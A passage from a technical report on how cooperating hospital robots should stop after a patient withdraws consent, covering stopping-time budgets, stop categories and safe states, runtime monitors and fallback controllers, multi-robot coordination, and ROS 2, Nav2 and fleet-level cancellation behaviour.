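The illustrative braking rate is cautious for a light arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) cites a UR5 arm's datasheet for a stopping time of 0.15 seconds at medium speed. If the bedside arm could stop from 0.5 m/s in that time, the allowable delay would rise from 0.75 to about 0.93 seconds. The gain would be greater when someone is walking towards the arm, because they would cover 0.24 m during braking instead of 0.8 m.

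Stopping times measured on working systems include more than braking time. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports a median of 0.22 seconds from detecting a contact to a complete stop, during which the robot moved 1.5 cm. Its average speed over that distance was only about 7 cm/s, so the arm was probably moving well below 0.5 m/s in a typical case. The median doesn't show how long the slowest stops took.

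Published calculations need checking before reuse. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of 0.236 m for a UR10e arm, before any allowance for the sensor. It combines a speed of 5 m/s with a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm, which are configured limits, not measurements. An arm braking evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds would travel 250 mm. To meet both limits, it would have to be moving at about 1 m/s.

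A robot's stopping time depends on its speed, its load and how far its arm is extended. Hartmann and colleagues note that manufacturers must now supply data at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum for each. The requirement applies only to robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance. If a robot has such a function, an engineer can use the configured limit in the budget, provided the robot keeps to it.

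Pilz says engineers who measure the response time for ISO 13855 use the highest of ten results. If one stop in a hundred were unusually slow, ten trials would miss it about 90% of the time. Software also contributes to the reaction time, and functional safety standards require its worst-case execution time, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*.

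Robots also change with use. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, load, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In its worked example, the formula requires a separation of 1.90 m, so a person 2.0 m away seems safe. When the calculation accounts for the day's conditions, the robot is 0.86 m too close.

A walking robot's stopping time is even harder to predict. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride. The paper therefore bases the separation distance on the longest stopping time measured so far, and it does not claim that the result is certified.

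When several robots share a space, each one also needs room to brake if another stops in front of it. Yu and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications*, criticise earlier work that claimed safety by assuming unlimited deceleration. In their method, each robot calculates in advance the area it needs to brake from each part of the workspace, then uses that area to check for conflicts with its neighbours. They prove that the robots avoid collisions and test the method in two numerical case studies. On a ward, if a halt stops the bedside robot in a doorway, the nurse robot should not run into it.

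### Deadlines set by an irreversible step

The formulas so far keep a robot away from a person, but the bedside robot has to reach the patient to give her the tablet. ISO 10218-2 has a separate method for contact, power and force limiting, which allows a robot to touch someone if the force and pressure stay low enough. Hartmann and colleagues count limits for 29 body regions. These limits protect the patient from injury, but a robot that stays within them can still give her a tablet she has refused.

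For consent, the deadline is the moment after which stopping no longer prevents the effect. With the tablet, this may be when the robot tells its gripper to open. Once the gripper has let go, stopping the arm achieves nothing. The latest useful refusal comes at

t(refusal) = t(step) − t(delay)

where t(step) is the time of the irreversible step and t(delay) covers everything from the patient's act to the point where the controller can block that step. If the delay is 0.75 seconds, a refusal half a second before release is too late, even if the arm is standing still. The patient may be able to spit the tablet out, but the robot can no longer help her.

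One remedy is to pause before the irreversible step. If the robot holds the tablet in front of the patient for two seconds before releasing it, a refusal in the first 1.25 seconds will still prevent the release. The pauses would add one minute to a round of 30 patients. If the patient can use her hands, a better remedy is to offer the tablet in a cup and let her pick it up. She then takes the irreversible step herself, so a late halt signal matters much less.

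A surgical robot must stop an incision before the blade touches the skin. Suppose the robot lowers the blade at 10 mm/s and can brake at 100 mm/s² (illustrative figures). With a 0.75-second delay, the blade travels 7.5 mm before braking and 0.5 mm during it. A refusal must come while the blade is at least 8 mm above the skin, plus whatever margin the surgeon wants. Once the cut has begun, stopping halfway may be dangerous, so the choice of safe state matters as much as the stopping time.

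Other effects build up gradually. If a robot injects a drug at 0.2 ml per second, a 0.75-second delay adds 0.15 ml after the refusal. The extra dose grows with the delay, so there is no single last moment to stop. Whoever sets the time budget has to decide how much extra is acceptable, which for some drugs may be very little.

The robots in the chain therefore have different deadlines for the same refusal. The bedside robot may have 0.45 seconds to stop after the refusal is recognized. The pharmacy robot is preparing a dose that nobody will receive for several minutes, so it can take much longer, as long as it stops before another robot gives that dose to the patient. Sending the signal to the bedside robot first would give the fastest route to the robot with the least time to stop.

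## What should each robot do when it is told to halt?

A robot that receives a halt signal in time can still cause harm if it responds in the wrong way. The condition it should reach after a halt is called the safe state, in which it may still be moving or powered. The pharmacy robot can put down whatever it is holding and wait, but a robot holding up a patient, as MammoBot does, has no such simple option.

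### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for a robot arm:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

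How a machine should stop depends on what it does and on an assessment of its risks, according to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial drives. Removing power immediately prevents a robot's motors from pushing anyone, but gravity and momentum still act on the robot, with results that differ by type of robot.

| Robot | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm offering a tablet | Brakes hard and may leave its path | Stops on its path, but cannot draw back until someone restores power | Stops on its path and can then draw back |
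| Wheeled base | Coasts unless it has brakes | Stops, but needs brakes to stay put on a slope | Stops and holds its position |
| Drone | Falls | Lands, then switches off its rotors | Hovers until the battery runs low |
| Walking robot | Drops or topples | Sits or lies down, then switches off | Stands still while it keeps balancing |
| Robot holding a patient | Drops her or, if it has brakes, traps her | Safe only if it sets her down before the power goes off | Keeps holding her and can still lower her |

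Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that an arm's joints keep turning through inertia after the motors lose power, so the brakes have to engage as the power is cut. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A few centimetres of sideways movement could matter a great deal beside a patient's face. A Category 2 stop is probably the best choice when a patient refuses a tablet, provided the gripper keeps its hold. A gripper that opens when it loses power could drop the tablet into the patient's mouth.

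A wheeled robot may keep rolling after a category 0 stop. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the drive coasts, because the function that removes the motor's torque is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a moving motor. If friction slowed a coasting nurse robot at an illustrative 0.2 m/s², the robot would roll about 0.63 m from a speed of 0.5 m/s, five times as far as under the braking in the time budget. Going down a 1-in-20 ramp, it would speed up, because gravity would outweigh the friction.

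A drone that lost power two metres above the floor would hit whatever was below it after about 0.64 seconds, at roughly 6 m/s. Its controlled stop is a landing, which needs a clear space, so a drone over a patient's bed would have to keep flying for a few seconds after the refusal.

Walking robots also need time and space to stop. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers one setting for its four-legged robot Spot that cuts motor power immediately and another that makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages programmers to use the second setting where possible, because the robot drops if it suddenly loses power. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for another four-legged robot advises assuming a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes. The flat-ground figure alone exceeds the 0.60 m clearance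 in the tablet budget.

Each robot needs its own equipment for carrying out a halt, even if the signal comes from another machine. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, that had its safety controller outside the robot. When communication failed, the robot fell over. The company later added an onboard safety computer and a category 1 stop so that Digit could stop under control after losing contact.

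### Rules for robots that can fall over

Most robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stays upright by itself. In a report on standards for humanoids, IEEE (2025) notes that braking every joint and switching off the power is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm. A humanoid locked in the same way may topple. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

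The international standards body ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, and Mint reports that the expert panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards leave a gap: the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial settings.

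One difficulty is deciding how much the rules should prescribe. Novanta, a component maker in the drafting group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The Information reports that roboticists are divided over how strict the rules should be.

Even the finished standard would not cover the hospital chain. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out airborne robots and robots in non-industrial settings, such as medical robots. ISO 13482 is more relevant to hospital care, but IEEE found that its stability requirements rely on wheelchair tests and do not address robots that balance themselves. A proposed revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits or test methods, according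 to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). A hospital that bought a walking care robot today would therefore depend largely on the manufacturer's own evidence.

That evidence is hard to produce. Safety engineers usually rate a protective function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, but a walking robot can fall on a wet floor with every component working. IEEE therefore argues that the success rate of whole behaviours is a better measure. It also says there are no agreed test methods yet for balance as a safety function.

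Manufacturers have partial answers. Neura Robotics' founder told Mint that the company's two-legged robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself to reduce the danger to people nearby. Dexmate puts its robots on heavy wheeled bases. Wheels seem more sensible for a ward with level floors, because a wheeled robot stays upright during every category of stop.

### The safe state changes during the task

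IEEE proposes five levels for describing what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0 it loses power, and at level 1 it uses brakes. At level 2 it curls up to take up less space, whatever is around it. At level 3 it senses its surroundings and plans a way to a safe state. At level 4 it always works so that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by keeping a posture from which it would fall away from people.

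Level 4 is demanding because it requires the robot to prepare for a halt before anyone asks for one. Even for the tablet, the right response changes within a few seconds. When the arm is a metre away, it can stop and wait. When the tablet is at the patient's lips, stopping would leave the arm close to her face, so it should stop and then draw back slowly along the path it took. After the gripper has released the tablet, the arm should still move away, and the robot should alert staff that the patient may have swallowed medicine she refused.

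Deciding how to halt is harder when the robot is lifting someone. Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to move a patient from her bed to a chair, and only the bed and the chair can take her weight. If she refuses after 5 seconds, the robot can set her down soonest by returning her to the bed, which would take 5 seconds. If she refuses after 14 seconds, the chair is closer, at 6 seconds away, but continuing to it would complete the transfer she has just refused.

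The nurse robot sending the halt signal probably has no data on which stage the lift has reached. It should therefore signal that permission has ended, and the lifting robot should select the response that engineers and clinicians have approved for that stage. Safety then depends partly on the lifting robot identifying the stage correctly. If its sensors give conflicting readings about whether it is carrying the patient's weight, it should act as if it is, because holding a patient too long is usually less dangerous than dropping her.

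### When setting someone down means touching her again

Suppose the patient says "don't touch me" while the robot is holding her in the air. This is a clearer refusal than "stop", but the robot can't obey it literally without dropping her.

The clinical guidance described earlier allows for this, because staff should end a procedure at once only if stopping carries no immediate risk. A human carer would keep hold of the patient until she was sitting or lying down, and it would be strange to require a robot to let go sooner.

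The better justification for still holding a patient after she withdraws consent is that letting go would injure her. This applies only while the robot is carrying her weight, and it covers only the contact needed to put her down. Presumed consent is a weaker defence because it applies only when there was no time to ask, and this patient has just said no.

Designers could stretch "safe completion" to cover whatever the robot was already doing. A robot that put the tablet in the patient's mouth because withdrawing the arm was awkward would be overriding her refusal. One safeguard is to require every movement after a refusal to reduce either the robot's hold on the patient or the harm from releasing her. This rule would let the robot draw its arm back but not give the tablet. A robot moving her to the chair could continue only if returning her to the bed would be clearly more dangerous, and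 saving eight seconds probably isn't enough to justify continuing.

Engineers face a similar conflict even when consent is not at issue. IEEE notes that most safety standards forbid stops that create new hazards, yet a moving humanoid may have to take an extra step or swing its arms to avoid falling. These movements could hit someone. IEEE wants standards for particular settings to determine which movements are acceptable. A standard for care settings would also need to consider which of those movements a patient may refuse.

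Staff can settle part of this before the lift by telling the patient how the robot will set her down if she changes her mind, and asking whether she accepts that. If she objects to ever being lowered by a machine, the robot should not lift her. Her agreement doesn't remove the later conflict, since she can change her mind about that too, but the movement will surprise her less.

### Handing control to a simpler program

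The program that moves the bedside arm may be a model trained on examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers cannot easily prove what such a model will do after a halt signal. Runtime assurance addresses this by pairing the complex program with a simple controller that engineers can verify. A monitor watches the robot and switches control to the simple controller before the complex program can do harm. The Simplex architecture is a well-known version of this approach.

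The monitor has to act while the simple brake controller can still stop the arm in time, so verifying that controller alone is not enough. In the tablet example, suppose the monitor and the handover together take 0.05 seconds. At 0.5 m/s the arm covers 0.025 m in that time and 0.125 m while braking, and the margin adds 0.10 m. The monitor must therefore take control from the model while the arm is at least 0.25 m from the patient, even if the model seems to be slowing the arm correctly.

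Robot developers usually build these handovers separately for each application. Lee, Chae and Park (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, propose moving them into the middleware. The developer would write a profile for each learned model, declaring the range of outputs it may produce, how much computing time it may use and the conditions under which its outputs remain trustworthy. ROS 2 and its communication layer would then enforce the profile in three ways:

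- "Projection" checks each command before the model's node publishes it, and can drop it or replace it with the last acceptable one.
- "Isolation" reserves processor time and network capacity for the model, so that it neither overruns nor starves other programs.
- "Transfer" hands control to a verified fallback when the checks fail.

The three are worth combining because a single check can miss a failure. In Lee and colleagues' example, a steering command is safe in itself but arrives late because the model took too long to compute it. The safety filter passes the command, the scheduler records a late task, and nothing triggers the fallback. ROS 2 can already report a missed deadline and switch some programs between active and inactive states, but it has no built-in way to trigger a verified fallback when a deadline is missed.

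A halt signal could use this mechanism, with "permission has ended" as one more reason to transfer control, but the proposal would need changes. Repeating the last acceptable command is risky after a refusal if that command was "move forward at 0.5 m/s". The sample profile allows the model forward speeds of 0 to 1.5 m/s and no reverse, so the fallback would have to back the robot away from the patient. The profile also names only one fallback, although a robot holding a tablet and a robot holding a patient need different ones.

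Returning to normal operation is a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues would give control back to the model once its resource use was back within bounds, but they do not specify how long it should behave well first. After consent is withdrawn, a robot needs fresh consent to resume the refused part of the task, however well it has behaved.

The proposal is a position paper with no implementation. Its profile doesn't prove that the declared limits are correct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that faults below the middleware, such as a network card reordering messages, could defeat the enforcement. They also ask whether checking every command would be fast enough for a robot controlled 1,000 times a second.

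### When one stopped robot blocks another

A response that is safe for one robot can create a hazard for the next. If two arms are supporting a patient and only one stops, she may tilt. If the bedside robot halts in a doorway, it could block a resuscitation team.

In *Provably Safe and Deadlock-Free Execution of Multi-Robot Plans under Delaying Disturbances*, Cap, Gregoire and Frazzoli (2016) study how delays affect robots following a shared plan. In their example, two robots need to use the same narrow corridor, and the plan sends one through before the other. If the first is late and the second keeps to its schedule, they meet in the middle and collide or block each other.

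The simplest remedy is to stop every robot whenever one has to stop. Suppose that in each second every robot has an independent probability q of being held up, perhaps by someone crossing its path. All n robots are free to move with probability (1−q)ⁿ, so the expected travel time is

T(all-stop) = E / (1−q)ⁿ

where E is the expected travel time without disturbances. With q = 0.1 and ten robots, journeys take about 2.9 times as long. With fifty robots they take about 194 times as long, which would turn a 25-second trip into one of more than 80 minutes. A robot that only had to wait for its own disturbances would need E/(1−q), or about 1.1 times the normal travel time.

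Cap and colleagues' alternative, RMTRACK, lets the other robots continue as long as they pass through shared places in the planned order. Let xᵢ be the number of steps robot i has completed in its own plan. If robot i is ahead of robot j, it may take its next step only if

Cᵢⱼ ∩ ({xᵢ+1} × {xⱼ, …, xᵢ+1}) = ∅

where Cᵢⱼ is the set of all pairs of steps at which the two robots would collide. In other words, robot i must not enter a place that robot j still has to pass through on the way to the same step.

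Suppose the plan takes the bedside robot through a doorway at step 7 and the nurse robot through it at step 10. If the bedside robot is delayed at step 4 when the nurse robot reaches step 9, the nurse robot must wait until the bedside robot has cleared the doorway, because the plan sends the bedside robot through first.

Cap and colleagues prove that the robots never collide, provided the original plan leaves a margin of one step between them. They also prove that the robots never block one another permanently. The robot furthest behind always has permission to move, so at least one robot can advance unless an outside disturbance stops it. In simulations of an empty hall, an office corridor and a warehouse, with between 10 and 50 robots, RMTRACK's average travel times stayed close to the lower bound, while all-stop quickly became impractical as disturbances grew more frequent. In the worst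 case, though, RMTRACK is no faster than all-stop.

These results only partly apply when a patient withdraws consent. The proof that every robot arrives assumes that each delayed robot can eventually continue, but a patient's refusal may be permanent. If the bedside robot halts permanently at step 4, the nurse robot will wait forever outside a doorway that the bedside robot will never use. All-stop is worse because the whole fleet would wait for one robot that no longer has permission to move.

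For the hospital's three robots, all-stop would multiply travel time by only about 1.4 at q = 0.1, so it may be a reasonable way to gain a few seconds while the system determines what the refusal covers. Even then, each robot must stop by going to its own safe state, because one may be holding another patient. If the refusal stands, the system should remove the cancelled journey from the plan, treat the halted robot as an obstacle and calculate new routes for the others. Cap and colleagues warn that replanning can take too long to be practical. A simpler precaution is to keep robots from stopping in doorways by letting them enter only when there is room to stop on the other side.

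## What happens when a running robot task is cancelled?

Before the bedside robot can move to its safe state, its software has to receive and act on a request to stop. In ROS 2, a program usually makes that request by cancelling an action, the mechanism for long tasks. An action has a client, which requests the task, and a server, which carries it out. Each request for a task is called a goal. When the pharmacy robot sends the bedside robot a request to give a tablet, the pharmacy robot is the client and the bedside robot is the server.

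### The messages behind an action

In the design article for ROS 2 actions, Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) build each action from three services and two topics.

| Part | Type | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| send_goal | Service | The request for a task, and the server's yes or no |
| get_result | Service | A request for the outcome, and the outcome once the task has ended |
| cancel_goal | Service | A request to cancel one or more goals, and the server's reply |
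| feedback | Topic | Progress reports, as often as the server's developer chooses |
| status | Topic | The state of the goals the server has accepted, whenever a state changes |

The pharmacy robot generates an identifier for the goal, a number so long that two clients are very unlikely to pick the same one. It sends the identifier with the goal to the bedside robot, which accepts or rejects the goal. If the goal is accepted, the pharmacy robot immediately requests the result and receives it when the task ends.

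An accepted goal has six possible states. While the goal is active it is "accepted", "executing" or "canceling", and it ends as "succeeded", "aborted" or "canceled". (ROS 2 uses the American spelling.)

If the patient refuses the tablet, the pharmacy robot can call cancel_goal with the goal's identifier. The bedside robot's server may reject the request. It replies with a code, such as OK, REJECTED or INVALID_GOAL_ID, and a list of the goals it will attempt to cancel. An OK only moves the goal into the canceling state, and the server's code may then carry out shutdown steps before it reports the goal as canceled. Biggs and colleagues direct the client to the status topic and the result service to find out whether the goal was canceled.

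In *What does "ACCEPTED" and "CANCELING" states do in the action state machine?*, a question on the ROS forum, a developer quotes the official definition of canceling, which mentions "clean up" by the server, and asks where that clean-up code should go. A function called handle_cancel answers the request, but the code that moves the arm is separate and has to check whether the goal is canceling, then brake. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it may use up to 0.1 of the 0.45 seconds left in the tablet budget. If its developer forgot the check, the server still replies OK to the request, but the arm delivers the tablet anyway.

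If the bedside robot replies almost at once, its arm code detects the cancellation 0.1 seconds later, and braking takes 0.5 seconds, the pharmacy robot receives the OK about 0.6 seconds before the arm stops. A goal can also go from canceling to succeeded, for instance if the gripper had already released the tablet when the code checked. A program that treats the OK as confirmation that the task has stopped would not account for the remaining movement or for a dose already released.

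### Which goals does a request cancel?

A cancel request has two fields, a goal identifier and a time, and the sender can leave either at zero. ROS's *Function rcl_action_process_cancel_request* gives the rule for each combination.

| Identifier | Time | Goals the server will try to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Every goal on that server |
| Zero | Set | Every goal it accepted at or before that time |
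| Set | Zero | Only the goal with that identifier |
| Set | Set | The goal with that identifier, and every goal it accepted at or before that time |

The all-zero request is useful after a refusal because the sender doesn't need to know any identifiers. But it reaches only one server, so if the bedside robot has one server for its arms and another for its wheels, the sender has to contact both. The request may also cancel too much. If one server is running a goal to offer the tablet and a goal to support the patient's back, the request applies to both, which is wrong for a patient who said "Not the medicine, but stay".

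A developer could make the same mistake by filling in both fields. If they enter the tablet goal's identifier and, out of habit, the current time, they also ask the server to cancel the back support goal it accepted ten minutes earlier.

Cancelling all goals accepted before a given time can miss recent ones. One of the cancelling steps in Nav2, a widely used navigation package for ROS 2, requests that a server cancel every goal accepted more than 10 milliseconds ago, a gap its developers added to avoid a communication error. A goal accepted 5 milliseconds ago is not cancelled. When the client and server run on different robots, a difference between their clocks also shifts the cutoff. If the server's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead, the request misses goals accepted in the last 60 milliseconds.

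### Passing the cancellation down the chain

In the hospital chain, the pharmacy robot is the server for the nurse robot's delivery goal as well as the client for the tablet goal. If the patient's refusal reaches the nurse robot first, a complete cancellation goes like this:

1. The nurse robot asks the pharmacy robot to cancel the delivery.
2. The pharmacy robot replies OK, and the delivery goal enters the canceling state.
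3. The pharmacy robot looks up the identifier of the tablet goal and asks the bedside robot to cancel it.
4. The bedside robot replies OK, stops its arm, draws back and reports the tablet goal as canceled.
5. The pharmacy robot finishes its own clean-up and reports the delivery goal as canceled.

ROS 2 defines the messages for every step, but the third step happens only if the pharmacy robot's developers wrote code for it. The middleware handles the delivery and the tablet as unrelated goals on two servers, and the protocol doesn't record that one led to the other.

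The order of the work inside the pharmacy robot makes a large difference. If it spends two seconds putting a bottle back on the shelf before it contacts the bedside robot, the halt signal arrives long after the deadline. It should forward the request first and tidy up afterwards. It should also wait for the bedside robot's result before reporting its own goal as canceled, or else the nurse robot could tell the patient that everything has stopped while an arm is still moving towards her. (How to prove that every child task has ended is a harder problem.)

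If the pharmacy robot has crashed, the nurse robot gets no reply, and the bedside robot carries on because the action protocol doesn't end a goal when the client that sent it disappears. After a restart, the pharmacy robot may no longer have the tablet goal's identifier unless its developers programmed it to save the identifier to permanent storage. The nurse robot could send the bedside robot an all-zero request, but only if it has a record that the bedside robot is involved.

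The pharmacy robot may reject the cancellation for a reason unrelated to the patient. For example, its developers may have decided not to let it be interrupted while closing a controlled-drugs cabinet. A simple program would return REJECTED and send nothing to the bedside robot. The better design separates the decision to stop from the decision to forward the cancellation, so the robot can finish closing the cabinet and still forward the cancellation at once.

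**If the pharmacy robot has lost its record of the tablet goal,** it replies OK, stops only its own work and reports that the cancellation succeeded. This may be the worst of the three failures because the nurse robot gets no sign that anything went wrong.

If the middle robot is faulty, the nurse robot can contact the bedside robot directly. The nurse robot won't have the tablet goal's identifier, because the pharmacy robot generated it. But the bedside robot publishes the state of its goals on its status topic, and any program that subscribes can read the identifiers. Biggs and colleagues also saw value in letting users match goal identifiers to tasks in an existing database. Haklidir's delegation graph could be such a database, with an identifier on every arrow from one robot to the next.

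The patient may also refuse directly to the bedside robot, at the other end of the chain. That robot can stop its arm on its own, but a server can report a goal as canceled only after receiving a cancel request. The bedside robot would therefore have to report the tablet goal as aborted, just as it would for a jammed gripper, and the pharmacy robot might try again. Developers define the contents of the result message, so they could add a "patient refused" field to let the pharmacy robot distinguish a refusal from a fault.

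### What Nav2 does when a task halts

Nav2 routinely has to forward cancellations. It runs a behaviour tree, a branching plan of steps and conditions that it works through every 10 milliseconds by default. Some steps are clients of action servers, such as the server that drives the robot along a path. When something cancels the whole journey, Nav2 halts the tree by halting each step that is still running.

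The code that halts a step is in Nav2's *bt_action_node.hpp*, described here as of Kilted, the 2025 release of ROS 2. It first checks that the step is running and has a record of an accepted goal, and that the goal is still accepted or executing. If so, it requests the result and sends the cancel request. It then waits for the server's reply to the cancellation and, after that, for the result, with the same timeout for each. If either fails to arrive, it logs an error. In every case, it then marks the step as idle and moves on without retrying.

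The default timeout in Nav2's *Behavior-Tree Navigator* is 20 milliseconds. That is probably long enough for another program on the same computer to reply, but much too short for a robot to stop. If a server reports "canceled" only once the robot is at a standstill, after 0.5 seconds of braking, it would miss the deadline every time. The log would then show an error after each successful stop, and engineers who see that error every day may start to ignore it.

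The code also doesn't check the server's reply, so a REJECTED satisfies the first wait just as an OK does. A refusal would show up only as a missing result 20 milliseconds later, with the same log message as slow braking.

Raising the timeout creates a different problem if the tree halts its steps one after another. Suppose three steps are running, each with its own server, and the first two servers don't respond. With the default timeout, each unresponsive server delays the next request by 40 milliseconds, so the third cancel request is sent 80 milliseconds late. If an engineer raised the timeout to one second to leave time for braking, the third request would be sent four seconds late. Sending all the requests before waiting for any results would be better. In Nav2's 2026 release, Lyrical, *bt_action_server.hpp* has a separate timeout for cancelling during a halt, which at least lets engineers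 change that wait without changing the others.

Nav2 can also lose track of a goal. After sending one, a step waits up to the timeout for the server to acknowledge it. If the acknowledgement takes longer, say 25 milliseconds, the step stops waiting, discards its record of the pending goal and reports failure. The server may already have accepted the goal and started work, but a later halt sends it nothing because the step has no record of a goal to cancel. The same can happen if the step halts in the few milliseconds between sending the goal and receiving the acknowledgement. On a ward, this could occur if a patient says no just as the pharmacy robot hands over the task.

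Servers have lost goals too. A ROS 2 server could discard its record of a goal that had not yet produced a result once a timer ran out. At one point ROS 2's developers shortened the timer from 15 minutes to 10 seconds, less than some Nav2 tasks take, so Nav2 set its own limit of 900 seconds. According to Nav2's *Kilted to L-turtle*, the Lyrical version no longer needs that setting because ROS 2 no longer removes goals early. Robots on older releases may still depend on Nav2's setting.

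By default, Nav2 counts a step as a success if its goal is canceled while the behavior tree is still running, which can happen when the nurse robot sends the cancellation directly to the bedside robot's server. That may be reasonable for navigation, where someone wanted the robot to stop and it did. But suppose a hospital built its medicine round on the same code, with "offer the tablet" followed by "record the dose as taken". If the patient refuses and the arm stops, the first step still counts as a success, so the tree goes on to record a dose she never took.

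An older example, from March 2021, involves a premature status report. The log in *BT Navigator returns success before controller server completes goal* shows a cancelled journey and then a new one 29 seconds later. Nav2's navigator reported that the new journey had succeeded about 10 milliseconds after it began, when the program that drives the wheels had only just received its goal. A program that treated "succeeded" as proof that the robot was standing still would have been wrong, although the software has changed a great deal since then.

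### Cancelling orders in a fleet

Software that manages many robots works with whole orders, such as "take this trolley to ward 6". VDA 5050, a German standard for messages between a fleet controller and driverless transport vehicles, defines the command cancelOrder for cancelling an order. In version 2 of the standard, the vehicle stops where it is or at the next point on its route, depending on what it can do. It cancels the actions it has not yet started and those it can interrupt. The command stays in the "running" state until all movement and actions have ended, then changes to "finished".

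VDA 5050's "finished" is more useful to a patient than ROS 2's OK, because it describes the vehicle and not the request. A ROS 2 client can get similar information by waiting for the action's result, but only if the server's developer chose to report it at standstill. VDA 5050 requires this, but it doesn't make the vehicle stop any sooner. If the vehicle can stop only at points on its route and the next one is three metres away, it will drive three metres after the cancellation. Any action it can't interrupt will also run to its end, which is tolerable when a vehicle is lowering a pallet but not when a robot is giving a patient medication.

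Open-RMF is an open-source system that coordinates robots from different makers and connects them to lifts and doors. In *Robot enters lift without session when its ongoing task was cancelled*, a user reports that a robot drove into a lift it had no reservation for after Open-RMF cancelled its task and gave it another. A developer replies that later versions address several race conditions (faults that appear only when events happen in an unlucky order) involving lifts and cancellation. The fix he points to adds a delay before the system automatically releases a lift.

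When a task is cancelled, the robot may still be occupying something it reserved for that task. For example, a patient's refusal might cancel a delivery while the pharmacy robot is halfway through the lift doors. The software should end the robot's permission to deliver the medicine at once, but keep the lift reserved until the robot is clear of the doors.

### Checking actions from the outside

Hospitals can't rewrite the software of every robot they buy, but a monitor between clients and servers might enforce a refusal without changing either. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing monitoring tool, ROSMonitoring, to ROS 2 actions. Earlier versions could intercept topics and services but treated the five parts of an action as unrelated channels.

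In the new version, an engineer names the action once in a configuration file. The tool then creates relays for all three services and both topics and routes the traffic through them. For each message, the monitor sends the action, the step in its lifecycle and the goal's identifier to a separate program called an oracle, which holds the rules. The monitor waits for the oracle's verdict before it passes the message on.

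The monitor's response to a broken rule depends on how far the goal has progressed. If the server has not yet received the goal, the monitor sends the client a rejection. If the server has just accepted it, the monitor sends a cancel request and reports to the client that the server rejected the goal. If a feedback or status message breaks a rule, the monitor withholds the message and tries to cancel the goal it refers to.

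Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated Husky, a wheeled base with an arm and a gripper. Nav2 drove the base and MoveIt 2, a package for planning arm movements, controlled the arm. Neither package keeps track of whether the other's work makes its own unsafe. The oracle had three rules: the base may start driving only with the arm in one of two compact positions, the arm may not start a new movement during a drive, and the gripper may not open during a drive. The second rule reads

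G(arm_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active)

where G means "at every moment". In the first test, a program asked the arm to unfold during a five-metre drive. Without the monitor, the arm unfolded. With it, the arm stayed folded and the base drove on. In the second test, the robot was carrying a box and received a request to open its gripper after two metres. Without the monitor it dropped the box, and with the monitor it kept hold. Neither test required any change to Nav2, MoveIt 2 or the controllers.

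A rule for consent could take the same form:

G(tablet_request ⇒ permission_valid)

Once the patient had refused, the monitor would reject every new attempt to give her the tablet, including one from a planner that still had "give morning medicine" on its list. This would improve on cancellation alone.

Stopping an arm that is already moving is harder, because the monitor acts only when a message passes through it. If the bedside robot publishes feedback once a second, up to a second may pass before a message breaks the rule and triggers a cancel request. The tablet budget allows less than half a second. Another component would have to send the cancel request directly, with the monitor as a backup.

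When the monitor cancels a goal that the server has just accepted, it waits for the server to answer the cancel request, not for the robot to stop. It then tells the client that the server rejected the goal, although the arm may have started to move and still be braking. The monitor also deletes its own record of a goal once the server lists it among those it will try to cancel. The driving rules in the simulation avoid this problem because the oracle counts navigation as active until Nav2 reports a final state. A consent rule would likewise need to count a task as active until the server reports its final state.

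The monitor can even block a cancellation. If a cancel request breaks a rule, the monitor doesn't forward it and reports that the server refused it. A badly written rule could therefore keep an arm moving after the patient has said no. Engineers can choose which parts of an action to filter, and to respect withdrawn consent, they should probably log cancel requests and let them through unchecked.

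Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured how much time it takes to check every message, using an artificial task in which a server computes a short list of Fibonacci numbers and sends the growing list as feedback. They tested 7,600 combinations of the number of client-server pairs, the number of goals for each pair and the length of the list, running each combination five times with the monitor and five times without. The oracle approved everything, so the figures leave out the time needed to evaluate real rules. The median run took 6.52 times as long with the monitor. With a single client-server pair, the monitor added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action.

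The ratio looks alarming mainly because the tasks are so short. If a task takes time T without the monitor and the monitor adds c, then

slowdown = 1 + c/T

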